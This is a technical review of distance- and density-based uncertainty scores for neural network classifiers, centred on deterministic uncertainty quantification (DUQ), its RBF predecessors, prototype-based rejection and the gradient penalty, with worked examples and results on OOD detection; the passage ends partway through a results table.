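# Measuring a neural network's uncertainty by distance to class centroids and by feature density

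## Background: features, distances and two kinds of uncertainty

Distance and density scores estimate how unfamiliar an input is to a trained neural network. They use the input's features, the vector of numbers that the network computes just before its output layer, and indicate high uncertainty when those features lie far from those of the training data. Their main use is deferral, which means handing a decision to a human or another system instead of acting on the network's prediction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where an input far from the training data should prompt a doctor to check the result. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, would send both novel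 and ambiguous inputs to an expert. In either case, the system needs a signal that the network does not know the answer, and an ordinary classifier's output does not include one.

### The softmax output

A classifier network has two parts. The feature extractor turns the input, say the pixels of an image, into features, often several hundred numbers. The output layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂, … of the K classes into probabilities:

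pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) attributes much of the problem to this step, because the sum includes only the known classes, so they receive all of the probability whatever the input is. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The output therefore doesn't show whether the scores were low for every class. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes the assumption explicit by writing softmax as the probability of a class given the input and given that the input belongs to a known class.

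The closest a softmax output can come to "none of these classes" is a uniform distribution, with probability 1/K for each of the K classes. Softmax entropy measures how close an output is to that distribution. But a uniform distribution is also the right output for a familiar input that is equally likely to belong to any of the classes, and ordinary training does not reward the network for producing one on unfamiliar inputs. As van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, a developer would have to train on extra, unfamiliar data and hope that the effect carried over to other kinds of unfamiliar data.

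Far from its training data, a ReLU network can become almost certain of a class. In this common type of network, hidden units output either zero or their positive input. Hein and colleagues proved that when almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, the network eventually behaves as a single linear function, so the gaps between the logits keep growing and the probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues also showed that in a network built from radial basis functions, which fall towards zero with distance, every class probability instead approaches 1/K far from the training data.

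*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in terms of features. The logits reflect where the features lie relative to the boundaries between classes, so a point deep inside one class's region gets high confidence even if no training example fell near it.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

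Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits has no information about shoes, and adding labelled shoes to its training data would fix this. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and falls once that input is added to the set and the model is updated.

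Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels, and more data does not reduce it. The standard example is a scrawled digit halfway between a 3 and an 8. If ten people label it, five may write 3 and five may write 8. Softmax handles this case well by putting about half of the probability on each. Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs that the training distribution could have produced. An image of a shoe, for example, has no correct split of probability between 3 and 8.

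A model that defers uncertain cases may need to send both images to a human, but only the shoe is worth collecting more examples of. The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than these examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and features. Researchers also dispute whether distance in feature space captures epistemic uncertainty at all.

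### Out-of-distribution inputs and AUROC

Most experiments avoid that dispute by testing whether a method can detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which is easier to check. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD otherwise. For a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, any image without a handwritten digit is OOD. Far-OOD inputs are plainly different from the training classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, such as a pickup truck shown to a network trained on other kinds of truck. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warn that OOD detection is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and whether an input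 is OOD does not.

The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores 0.5 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair an OOD input with an in-distribution one. The OOD input at 0.9 scores higher than all three in-distribution inputs, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

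AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising 0.9 to 90 would not change it. It also doesn't determine the score at which a system should start deferring. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 catches both OOD inputs but also defers one familiar input, while a threshold of 0.7 defers no familiar inputs but misses one OOD input.

Softmax confidence can therefore rank inputs usefully even when its values are too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to an MNIST classifier and found that its top class received a probability of 91% on average. That is far too high for noise, but real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities, and ranking inputs by the top probability separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The ranking did much worse on subtler shifts. For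 a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.61 on weblog text, which resembles newspaper text. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected results from earlier papers in which softmax confidence rarely had an AUROC below 0.78. Any new score has to beat this baseline, which needs no extra computation and often works fairly well.

### Scoring an input by the position of its features

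The methods that try to do so keep a single network with fixed weights, pass each input through it once, and compute a score from where the input's features fall relative to the training features. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) call them deterministic uncertainty methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. Measuring distance between features instead of raw inputs is essential for images, because shifting a photograph of a dog two pixels sideways changes thousands of pixel values without changing the dog.

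Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for wanting a measure of familiarity. They treat prediction as a game in which nature may choose the worst possible labels for every input outside the training domain. The best strategy in that game is a mixture:

p(y | x) = P(x is in the domain) · p_model(y | x) + P(x is outside it) · 1/K

An ordinary classifier gives p_model but not the probability that the input is in the domain. Estimating that probability requires some notion of distance from the training data. The worst-case assumption is severe. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, an adversary would not choose a pickup truck to test a classifier of trucks, and a prediction that leans towards "truck" would be sensible for that input.

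Centroid methods describe the training features with one point per class, learned while the network trains, and measure uncertainty by the distance from an input's features to the nearest of these centroids. The main example is deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020. DUQ replaces softmax with a separate similarity to each centroid. Unlike softmax probabilities, these similarities need not sum to one, so they can all be close to zero when an input fits none of the classes.

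Density methods fit a probability density to the training features after training has finished, and treat low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, fits one Gaussian per class and keeps the softmax output for measuring ambiguity. Mahalanobis scores, which measure the distance to a class mean in units of the features' spread in each direction, belong to the same family. Fitting the density after training leaves the classifier's output layer and loss function unchanged, whereas DUQ changes both.

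Density methods and centroid methods both assume a shape. A fitted density has a particular shape, which may be wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the similarity behind DUQ, in its basic form, is a special case of the Mahalanobis approach in which the spread is equal in all directions, so a centroid method assumes a sphere around each centroid. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of brain–computer interfaces, therefore overstates the difference when it claims that distances avoid the risk of assuming the wrong shape.

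### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz condition

Both families fail under feature collapse, in which the feature extractor maps OOD inputs to the same features as training inputs. No score computed from the features alone can then tell them apart. Ordinary training encourages collapse because the loss rewards only the separation of known classes. The DUQ paper gives an example with two input variables and a label that depends, apart from some noise, only on the sign of the first. A network that ignores the second variable can still classify as well as possible, but it gives the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even if the second variable never exceeded 5 in training. This is a problem if the second variable is a patient's medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. A 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrates collapse with two clusters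 of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the plane almost onto a line and placed a point from an empty region on top of one of the classes.

The usual remedy is to make the feature extractor f roughly preserve distances. A map is bi-Lipschitz if it neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors, so that for every pair of inputs x and x′

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂.

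Here d is a distance between inputs and the middle term is the distance between their features. The lower bound enforces sensitivity by requiring different inputs to have different features, which rules out collapse. The upper bound enforces smoothness, so a tiny change in the input cannot cause a large change in the features. Smoothness is not enough by itself, because a function that sends every input to the same point is also smooth. The distance d should reflect meaningful differences between inputs, but Postels and colleagues observe that such a distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data and that common practice amounts to using Euclidean distance. For images, this is a distance between pixel values, which feature distances were supposed to improve on.

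Two tools encourage the condition without guaranteeing it. DUQ uses a gradient penalty, a training term that pushes the size of the output's gradient with respect to the input towards a target. DDU uses spectral normalization, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer stretches distances by at most a set factor. Spectral normalization alone gives only the upper bound. The lower bound also needs residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. If the learned part of each block stretches distances by at most α < 1, then m blocks together scale distances by a factor between (1 − α)ᵐ and (1 + α)ᵐ. This guarantee is loose: with α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the factor can be anywhere from about 0.001 to 58. The result also requires as many features as input dimensions, while most classifiers compress their inputs heavily. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation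 of distances impossible in practice and probably undesirable.

Even a loose constraint seems to improve OOD detection. In the 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two methods that put a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, on top of learned features. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. Without the constraint, one method scored an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, and the other scored 0.876. With it, they scored 0.959 and 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. The method that scored at chance level still classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the failure.

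Experiments usually compare these scores with deep ensembles. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their class probabilities. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty. A common measure of this disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

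## Scoring inputs by distance to learned class centroids

Training DUQ means shaping the features and placing the class centroids at the same time, which defeated many earlier attempts to build such networks.

### From features to a certainty score

Let f(x) be the vector of d features that the network computes from an input x. For each class c, DUQ multiplies this vector by a separate weight matrix W_c, which gives n numbers. The centroid e_c also consists of n numbers. An RBF kernel turns the distance between the two into a similarity:

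K_c(x) = exp( −(1/n) · ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2σ²) )

The factor 1/n averages the distance over components, so having more components does not by itself lower the score. The length scale σ sets how fast the kernel falls with distance. K_c is 1 if the transformed features coincide with the centroid and approaches 0 as they move away.

The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and that largest value is the certainty score. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, calls the score the maximum kernel distance and treats it as a measure of uncertainty, although it is a similarity. A system that ranks inputs by uncertainty has to use the negative of the score, or one minus the score.

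The matrices make up a large part of the model. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues set both d and n to 512, so each class's matrix has 262,144 weights and the ten matrices together have 2.6 million. An ordinary output layer would need about 5,000 weights. With 1,000 classes, the same design would need 262 million.

Each class has its own matrix so that it can ignore different features. Colour may be little help in recognising a truck but useful for identifying a frog. The truck matrix can then discard colour while the shared features keep it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues expect this to reduce feature collapse, though it cannot remove the problem. The score is a maximum over classes, so an input that differs from trucks only in ways the truck matrix ignores will still score like a familiar truck.

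The matrices also change the shape of the familiar region. Each centroid tracks the average of W_c f(x) over its class, so once the matrix settles, e_c is close to W_c μ_c, where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the class. The squared distance is then

(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ W_cᵀ W_c (f(x) − μ_c).

Points with equal scores for a class therefore form an ellipsoid in feature space, rather than the sphere that Mucsányi and colleagues describe for the basic form. The distance resembles a Mahalanobis distance, except that its matrix is learned through the classification loss instead of estimated from the spread of the features.

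Some later implementations of DUQ are simpler, such as the one in *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, which omits the class matrices and the factor 1/n. Length scales from the two versions are not comparable. With 512 components, a value of 0.1 in the original formula corresponds to about 2.3 in the simpler one.

### A worked example

With σ = 0.1, the denominator 2σ² is 0.02, and the kernel falls quickly:

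| Mean squared distance | Exponent | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | −2 | 0.14 |
| 0.09 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | −12.5 | 0.000004 |

Suppose a DUQ network is trained to classify shirts, shoes and bags, and an image lies at mean squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 from their centroids. The network predicts "shirt" with a certainty score of 0.61. Its scores for the three classes add up to about 0.75 rather than one.

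A second image lies at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.36, so its kernel values are all below 0.00001. "Shirt" is still the closest class, but the score is nearly zero, so the system can defer. A softmax over the same three exponents (−12.5, −15 and −18) would still give "shirt" a probability of 92%.

The kernel value depends on σ, so a value of 0.61 does not mean a 61% chance that the prediction is correct. With σ = 0.2, the same distance would give 0.88. Changing σ after training would not alter the ranking of inputs, since a larger distance always means a smaller kernel value. But the σ used during training affects which features the network learns.

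Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried values of the length scale σ up to 1 and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They chose 0.1 for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They acknowledge that this may not be the best value for detecting OOD inputs. On a toy problem with two variables, the length scale barely affected accuracy, but it had to be small to produce a sensible map of uncertainty.

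### A yes-or-no loss for each class

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ].

With two classes, an input might have kernel values of 0.6065 for the first and 0.0111 for the second. If the first class is correct, it contributes −log 0.6065 = 0.50 to the loss and the second contributes −log(1 − 0.0111) = 0.01, for a total of about 0.51. If the second class is correct, the loss is about 4.50 + 0.93 = 5.43.

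The logarithm in DUQ's loss prevents saturating gradients, one of the two faults that van Amersfoort and colleagues blame for the disappearance of RBF outputs from deep learning. A kernel is almost flat far from its centroid, so a badly placed example can receive almost no gradient. With σ = 0.1, moving an example from a mean squared distance of 0.25 to 0.16 from its own centroid raises its kernel value from 0.000004 to 0.0003. A squared-error loss, (1 − K_c)², would fall by less than 0.001. But −log K_c is the mean squared distance divided by 2σ², so DUQ's loss falls from 12.5 to 8. The pull towards the correct centroid therefore does not fade with distance, although the push away from wrong centroids does, which is harmless because the example is already far from them.

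### Moving the centroids by averaging

The other fault was unstable centroids. In DUQ, gradient descent adjusts the feature extractor and the matrices, while each centroid follows an exponential moving average of its class. For every minibatch, the small group of examples used in one training step, DUQ updates a count and a sum:

N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) n_c

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) Σ W_c f(x)

e_c = m_c / N_c

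Here n_c is the number of examples of class c in the minibatch, and the sum runs over those examples. The momentum γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999, so one unusual minibatch has little effect. Suppose every minibatch contains ten examples of a class, and one coordinate of the class centroid is 1. If the next ten examples average 2 in that coordinate, then with γ = 0.99 the centroid's coordinate moves to 1.01. If a class is absent from a minibatch, its count and sum shrink by the same factor, so its centroid does not change.

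Van Amersfoort and colleagues took this update from a 2017 paper on discrete representations by van den Oord and others. They state that, with the network held constant, it leads to the centroids that minimize the loss. That is true only of the part of the loss that pulls examples towards their own centroid, for which the class mean is the best position. The average ignores the other part, which would push a centroid away from examples of other classes, so the update gives up some optimality for stability.

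Averaging alone did not make training stable. The centroids kept moving further apart with every minibatch, probably because −log(1 − K_c) never quite reaches zero, so the network can always reduce the loss slightly by moving features away from the wrong centroids, and each centroid then follows its own class outwards. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, stopped the drift. Large distances tend to need large weights, so the penalty eventually outweighs the shrinking reduction in loss.

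With these changes, and without the gradient penalty that DUQ adds to counter feature collapse, the network classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A softmax network reached 94.1%.

### RBF networks before DUQ

Radial basis function (RBF) networks began as a way to interpolate between known data points with a smooth surface. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, computed the distance from an input to each of a set of centres, applied a fixed function to each distance and added up the results with adjustable weights. They fixed the centres in advance, either spreading them evenly over the data or choosing them from the training points, and the centres did not represent classes. Only the weights had to be fitted, and linear least squares finds the best ones directly, whereas gradient descent on an ordinary network can stop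 at a poor solution. Lowe (2015), in *Radial Basis Function Networks*, recalls that the idea came from the mathematics of approximating continuous functions and was slow to catch on.

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun and colleagues (1998) tested a radial basis function classifier that measured distance between raw inputs. It had 1,000 Gaussian units and misclassified 3.6% of MNIST digits. Their own network, LeNet-5, computed features first and used radial basis functions at the output, with one unit per class, and it misclassified 0.95%.

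Each RBF output unit in LeNet-5 measures the squared distance between 84 features and a code for its class. LeCun and colleagues set the codes by hand, making each one a stylized 7 × 12 picture of the character with every pixel equal to +1 or −1. Similar characters, such as the letter O and zero, therefore have similar codes. They also wanted the system to reject images that contained no character, and argued that RBF units suit this task because each responds only within a limited region, and untypical patterns are likely to fall outside it.

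Hand-set codes avoid a failure that appears as soon as the centres can move. If the loss is only the distance to the correct centre, the network can reduce it to zero by placing all centres at the same point and sending every input there. LeCun and colleagues prevented this with a second loss, which also pushes away the wrong classes and includes an imaginary "rubbish" class. If d_j is the squared distance to centre j and y is the correct class, the loss for one example is

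d_y + log( exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j) ).

The constant λ acts as the distance to the rubbish class. With λ = 20, an input at a distance of 30 from every real class almost certainly belongs to the rubbish class. Because λ adds a fixed term to the sum, absolute distance matters even though the formula otherwise resembles softmax.

Softmax outputs soon replaced this design. In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018), Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra trace the change to a slightly more accurate and faster-training successor of LeNet-5, and to the special settings that LeNet-5 needed to keep its sigmoid units from saturating. They also found a weakness in the 1998 loss. If an example's own centre is by far the nearest and lies well within λ, the two terms cancel, and the loss no longer pulls the example closer. Their replacement keeps pulling and pushes each wrong class away only up to a fixed margin:

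d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j)

Two years before DUQ, Habib Zadeh and colleagues described a network that also has one matrix per class. It rejects an input whose distance to every class exceeds a threshold. On a toy problem with three classes, a threshold on softmax confidence rejected only the strips between classes, while the distance threshold also rejected the large empty areas. They mainly wanted to resist adversarial attacks, and they tested on MNIST. They also noted that some inputs that should be rejected could map to accepted parts of feature space, a problem now called feature collapse.

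### Distances that a softmax cancels

A score computed from distances can still fail to measure how far away an input is. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, used no centroids. They found the k training examples whose features were nearest to those of the input and let them vote, with closer neighbours counting for more:

D(x) = Σ_{neighbours of the predicted class} exp(−distance) / Σ_{all k neighbours} exp(−distance)

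If an input has two neighbours of the predicted class at distance 1 and one neighbour of another class at distance 2, its score is about 0.84. Adding 10 to all three distances does not change the score, because the common factor cancels. The score therefore measures how much the neighbours agree on the class, although Mandelbaum and Weinshall describe it as an estimate of local density. An input far from all training data can still score 1.

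Their results also show that the distance score's performance depends on how the network is trained. They trained networks on STL-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and used SVHN house numbers as novel inputs. For an ordinarily trained network, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.798, slightly below the 0.810 of softmax entropy. Training with an extra loss that pulled examples of the same class together and pushed different classes apart raised the distance score's AUROC to 0.870 and entropy's to 0.857. With training on adversarially altered images, they were higher still, at 0.901 and 0.870.

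Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, replaced stored examples with learned prototypes, points that each represent a class. Gradient descent moves the prototypes while training the rest of the network, and the prediction is the class of the nearest prototype. Their main classification loss applies softmax to the negative squared distances. Yang and colleagues point out that this loss alone does not prepare a network to reject inputs. The boundary between two prototypes is the plane of points equally far from both, so the classes still divide up all of feature space. To make each class compact, they added a second term, the squared distance between an example and its own prototype.

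They then trained on MNIST digits and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the inputs to reject. At thresholds that accepted about 99.2% of the digits, the distance to the nearest prototype rejected 99.99% of the photographs. Softmax probabilities computed from the same distances rejected 96.3%, and an ordinary softmax network rejected 25%. Most of the gain came from compact features, and the rest from using the raw distance. This was an easy case, however, because photographs are very different from digits. The network was also about as accurate as softmax networks on CIFAR-10, which qualifies the claim by van Amersfoort and colleagues that they were the first to show such accuracy for RBF-type models. That group cites neither this work nor that of Habib Zadeh and colleagues.

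*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020), published in the same year as DUQ, separated the effect of distance from that of softmax. On a two-dimensional toy problem, softmax over distances gave uniform confidence across regions that extended to infinity. The learned points were also not true class centres, because softmax only requires each point to be nearer to its own class's examples than the other points are. With a separate yes-or-no output for each class, equal to 1 at the centre and falling towards 0 with distance, confidence was highest around the training data. This method follows the same principle as DUQ but does not use its kernel, class matrices or averaged centroids.

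Padhy and colleagues also found the distance-based version hard to train from scratch on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet. Its confidence was better calibrated on corrupted images, but its AUROC for OOD detection was poor because misclassified familiar images received low scores similar to those of OOD images. This overlap may be acceptable for deferral, since both kinds of image need further review.

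### Fixed or learned centres

Fixing the centres in place, as in LeNet-5, also prevents them from becoming unstable. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) placed one fixed anchor per class in logit space, at a distance of 10 along that class's axis. Their loss penalizes an example's distance from its own class's anchor, both in absolute terms and relative to its distances from the other anchors. After training, they moved each centre once, to the mean of its class's correctly classified training examples. At test time, they multiplied the distance to each centre by one minus a softmax-style score for that class, and rejected the input if the smallest product exceeded a threshold. To be accepted, an input must therefore be close to a class centre both in absolute terms and relative to the other centres.

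Miller and colleagues compared fixed centres with learned ones by holding out some classes of each dataset as unknowns. With their own loss, fixed centres raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.803 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.946 to 0.942 on SVHN. The gap grew with the number of classes, perhaps because each minibatch then contains fewer examples of each class from which to estimate its centre. DUQ also updates its centroids from few examples per class in each minibatch, though its high momentum averages them over many minibatches. A drawback of fixed centres is that they are all equally far apart, so their layout cannot reflect that a cat resembles a dog more than a truck.

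The AUROCs were much lower than in tests with very different datasets. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, the anchored method scored 0.801 and softmax confidence scored 0.677. The anchored method was clearly better, but it still misranked about one in five pairs of known and unknown inputs.

| Method | What an input is compared with | How training sets it | When the method rejects |
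|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues | One code per class | By hand at first, with learning as an option | All distances are large |
| Mandelbaum and Weinshall | Nearby training examples | No separate centres | Neighbours disagree |
| Yang and colleagues | One or more prototypes per class | Gradient descent | Nearest prototype is too far |
| Habib Zadeh and colleagues | One centre and matrix per class | Gradient descent | Smallest distance is too large |
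| Miller and colleagues | One anchor per class | Fixed, then moved once to the class mean | Smallest weighted distance is too large |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | One centroid and matrix per class | Moving average for the centroid, gradient descent for the matrix | Largest kernel value is too small |

Prototypes do not have to represent classes. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) places any number of them in a hidden layer and trains a small additional network to predict the main network's error from an input's similarities to these prototypes. This extends the idea to tasks without a single class per image, such as depth estimation. The uncertainty comes from the predicted error, so it depends only indirectly on distance to the training data.

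### Prototype rejection in 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems train the feature extractor first, then compute each class's prototype by averaging features. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) describes a system that identifies people by their veins. It averages the features of seven images per person to form a prototype, and rejects a new image if its similarity to every prototype is below a threshold. Computing the prototypes requires no images of unknown people, but the system sets the threshold on validation data that includes people treated as unknown.

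Class means describe a class more crudely than a trained classifier does, so *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) combines the two. It computes class means from the features of a frozen, pretrained image model, trains a small classifier on the same features, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unknown species. In *RSAJEV* (2026), a study of remote-sensing images with 14 known and 7 unknown classes, prototype and Mahalanobis scores separated known from unknown classes better than the model's symbolic output, which had an AUROC of 0.76.

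Using more prototypes per class can describe a varied class better, but it makes unknown inputs harder to reject. For given features, adding a prototype can never lower the highest similarity. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) reports this trade-off in a system that identifies which program generated a voice recording. Extra prototypes helped tell known generators apart but seemed to let more unknown ones through. The study also favours a different score, the margin between the best and second-best class, on the grounds that an unknown generator tends to match several known ones weakly. However, a familiar but ambiguous input would also have a small margin.

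Two studies change what the centres represent. *Few-shot Unknown Class Discovery of Hyperspectral Images with Prototype Learning and Clustering* (2025) adds a single anchor for all unknown classes. This anchor resembles the rubbish class of 1998, but it has its own training examples. *Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection* (2026) argues that prototypes learned independently can end up at arbitrary distances from one another, which makes a single distance threshold unreliable. Its training loss makes the distances between prototypes reflect visual or semantic relationships between classes, which equally spaced anchors don't capture.

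Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, object to using a single threshold. They found that methods which compare one score with one threshold often accept unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, and that a stronger feature extractor can make this worse. DUQ's largest kernel value is one such score. Their method instead checks whether an input has enough evidence for the predicted class, combining evidence from that class's neighbourhood with a global measure of what the known classes leave unexplained. It weights the two using only examples from known classes. On fine-grained image sets, including bird species and aircraft models, it accepted far fewer unknowns with high confidence while rejecting the same share of known images.

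## The gradient penalty and how well the centroid method detects unfamiliar inputs

DUQ's training loss depends only on where the training examples lie in feature space. It pulls each example towards its own class's centroid and pushes it away from the others. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could map a picture of a house number far from every centroid or directly onto the "truck" centroid, with the same loss. In the second case, the certainty score would be close to 1.

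The score is therefore useful only if the features change with whatever makes an input unfamiliar. Van Amersfoort and colleagues added a gradient penalty to encourage this.

### The two-sided penalty

The penalty acts on the sum of an input's kernel values over all classes, S(x) = Σ_c K_c(x). The gradient ∇ₓS contains one number for each input variable, such as the brightness of a pixel, and gives the rate at which the sum changes with that variable. For each training example, DUQ adds this term to the loss:

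λ · ( ‖∇ₓS(x)‖² − 1 )²

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the gradient has length 1 and positive when it is longer or shorter. A one-sided penalty applies only to gradients longer than 1:

λ · max( 0, ‖∇ₓS(x)‖² − 1 )

With λ = 1, a gradient of squared length 2 gives a penalty of 1 in both versions. A squared length of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.56 in the two-sided version and 0 in the one-sided version, and a gradient of zero gives 1 and 0 respectively. The one-sided version therefore enforces only smoothness, while the two-sided version also requires the output to respond to changes in the input.

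Drucker and LeCun introduced gradient penalties in 1992, pushing the gradient towards zero to improve generalization. The target of 1 comes from work on generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns by competing with a second network. Gulrajani and others found that the two-sided penalty worked better for these networks, although their theory required only the one-sided one. Later researchers preferred the one-sided penalty for these generators, so it remains unclear from this work which version suits DUQ.

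The gradient penalty's target of 1 also conflicts with the classification loss. That loss is lowest when an example sits exactly on its centroid, but the kernel peaks there, so its gradient is zero. The conflict is mild because a small offset from the centroid is enough to produce a gradient. With a length scale of 0.1, an example at a mean squared distance of 0.0009 from its centroid still has a kernel value of 0.96.

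### Why the argument is incomplete

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The gradient points in the direction in which S changes fastest, and the penalty controls the rate of change only in that direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at each image the penalty has no effect on sensitivity in the 3,071 directions orthogonal to the gradient.

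The earlier example with two input variables shows how collapse can occur despite the penalty. The label depends on the first variable, and the network ignores the second. If S has a slope of 1 along the first variable, the penalty is zero, yet the input (1, 1000) has the same features as (1, 0).

The formula also applies at the training examples, so it does not directly control the slope in the empty regions where OOD inputs may lie. And because it uses the sum of the kernel values, the gradient is zero when one value rises as fast as another falls, even though the features are moving. A gradient of length 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the bi-Lipschitz condition.

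Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried more direct constraints, penalizing the gradients of the features themselves or of the separate kernel values, but these worked less well. Calculating all of these gradients takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the gradients' size from random combinations of the outputs. The estimates were noisy, and the method gave good results on toy data but not on larger datasets.

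They also tried a reversible feature extractor, which cannot map two different inputs to the same features. It too worked on toy data, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important reason these models work. This fits the view of Liu and colleagues that strictly preserving distances is undesirable.

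### Two moons

The argument for the two-sided penalty relies on a toy dataset called two moons, in which two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 1,000 points and plotted its certainty across the plane.

With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high on the crescents and low elsewhere, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, regions of high certainty extended far beyond the data, and the one-sided penalty was no better than using no penalty. This comparison is visual, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report no AUROC for the one-sided penalty on images, so it is unclear how much the second side matters for images.

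A deep ensemble did poorly on the same data. It was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its networks all divided the plane with nearly the same diagonal line and so their predictions differed little elsewhere. Gaussian processes can also produce DUQ's pattern, so the result is notable mainly because ordinary neural networks do not produce it.

### Clothing against handwritten digits

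The first image experiment trained a network with three convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST digits as OOD inputs. To keep the task from becoming too easy, the experiment applied the same brightness normalization to the digits and the clothing images, and its batch normalization layers, which rescale activations by their average and spread, used statistics from the training set. Statistics from a test batch containing only digits would have made the whole batch easy to recognise.

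The results below are averages over five runs. NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, served as a second OOD dataset.

| Penalty weight λ | Accuracy on clothing | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
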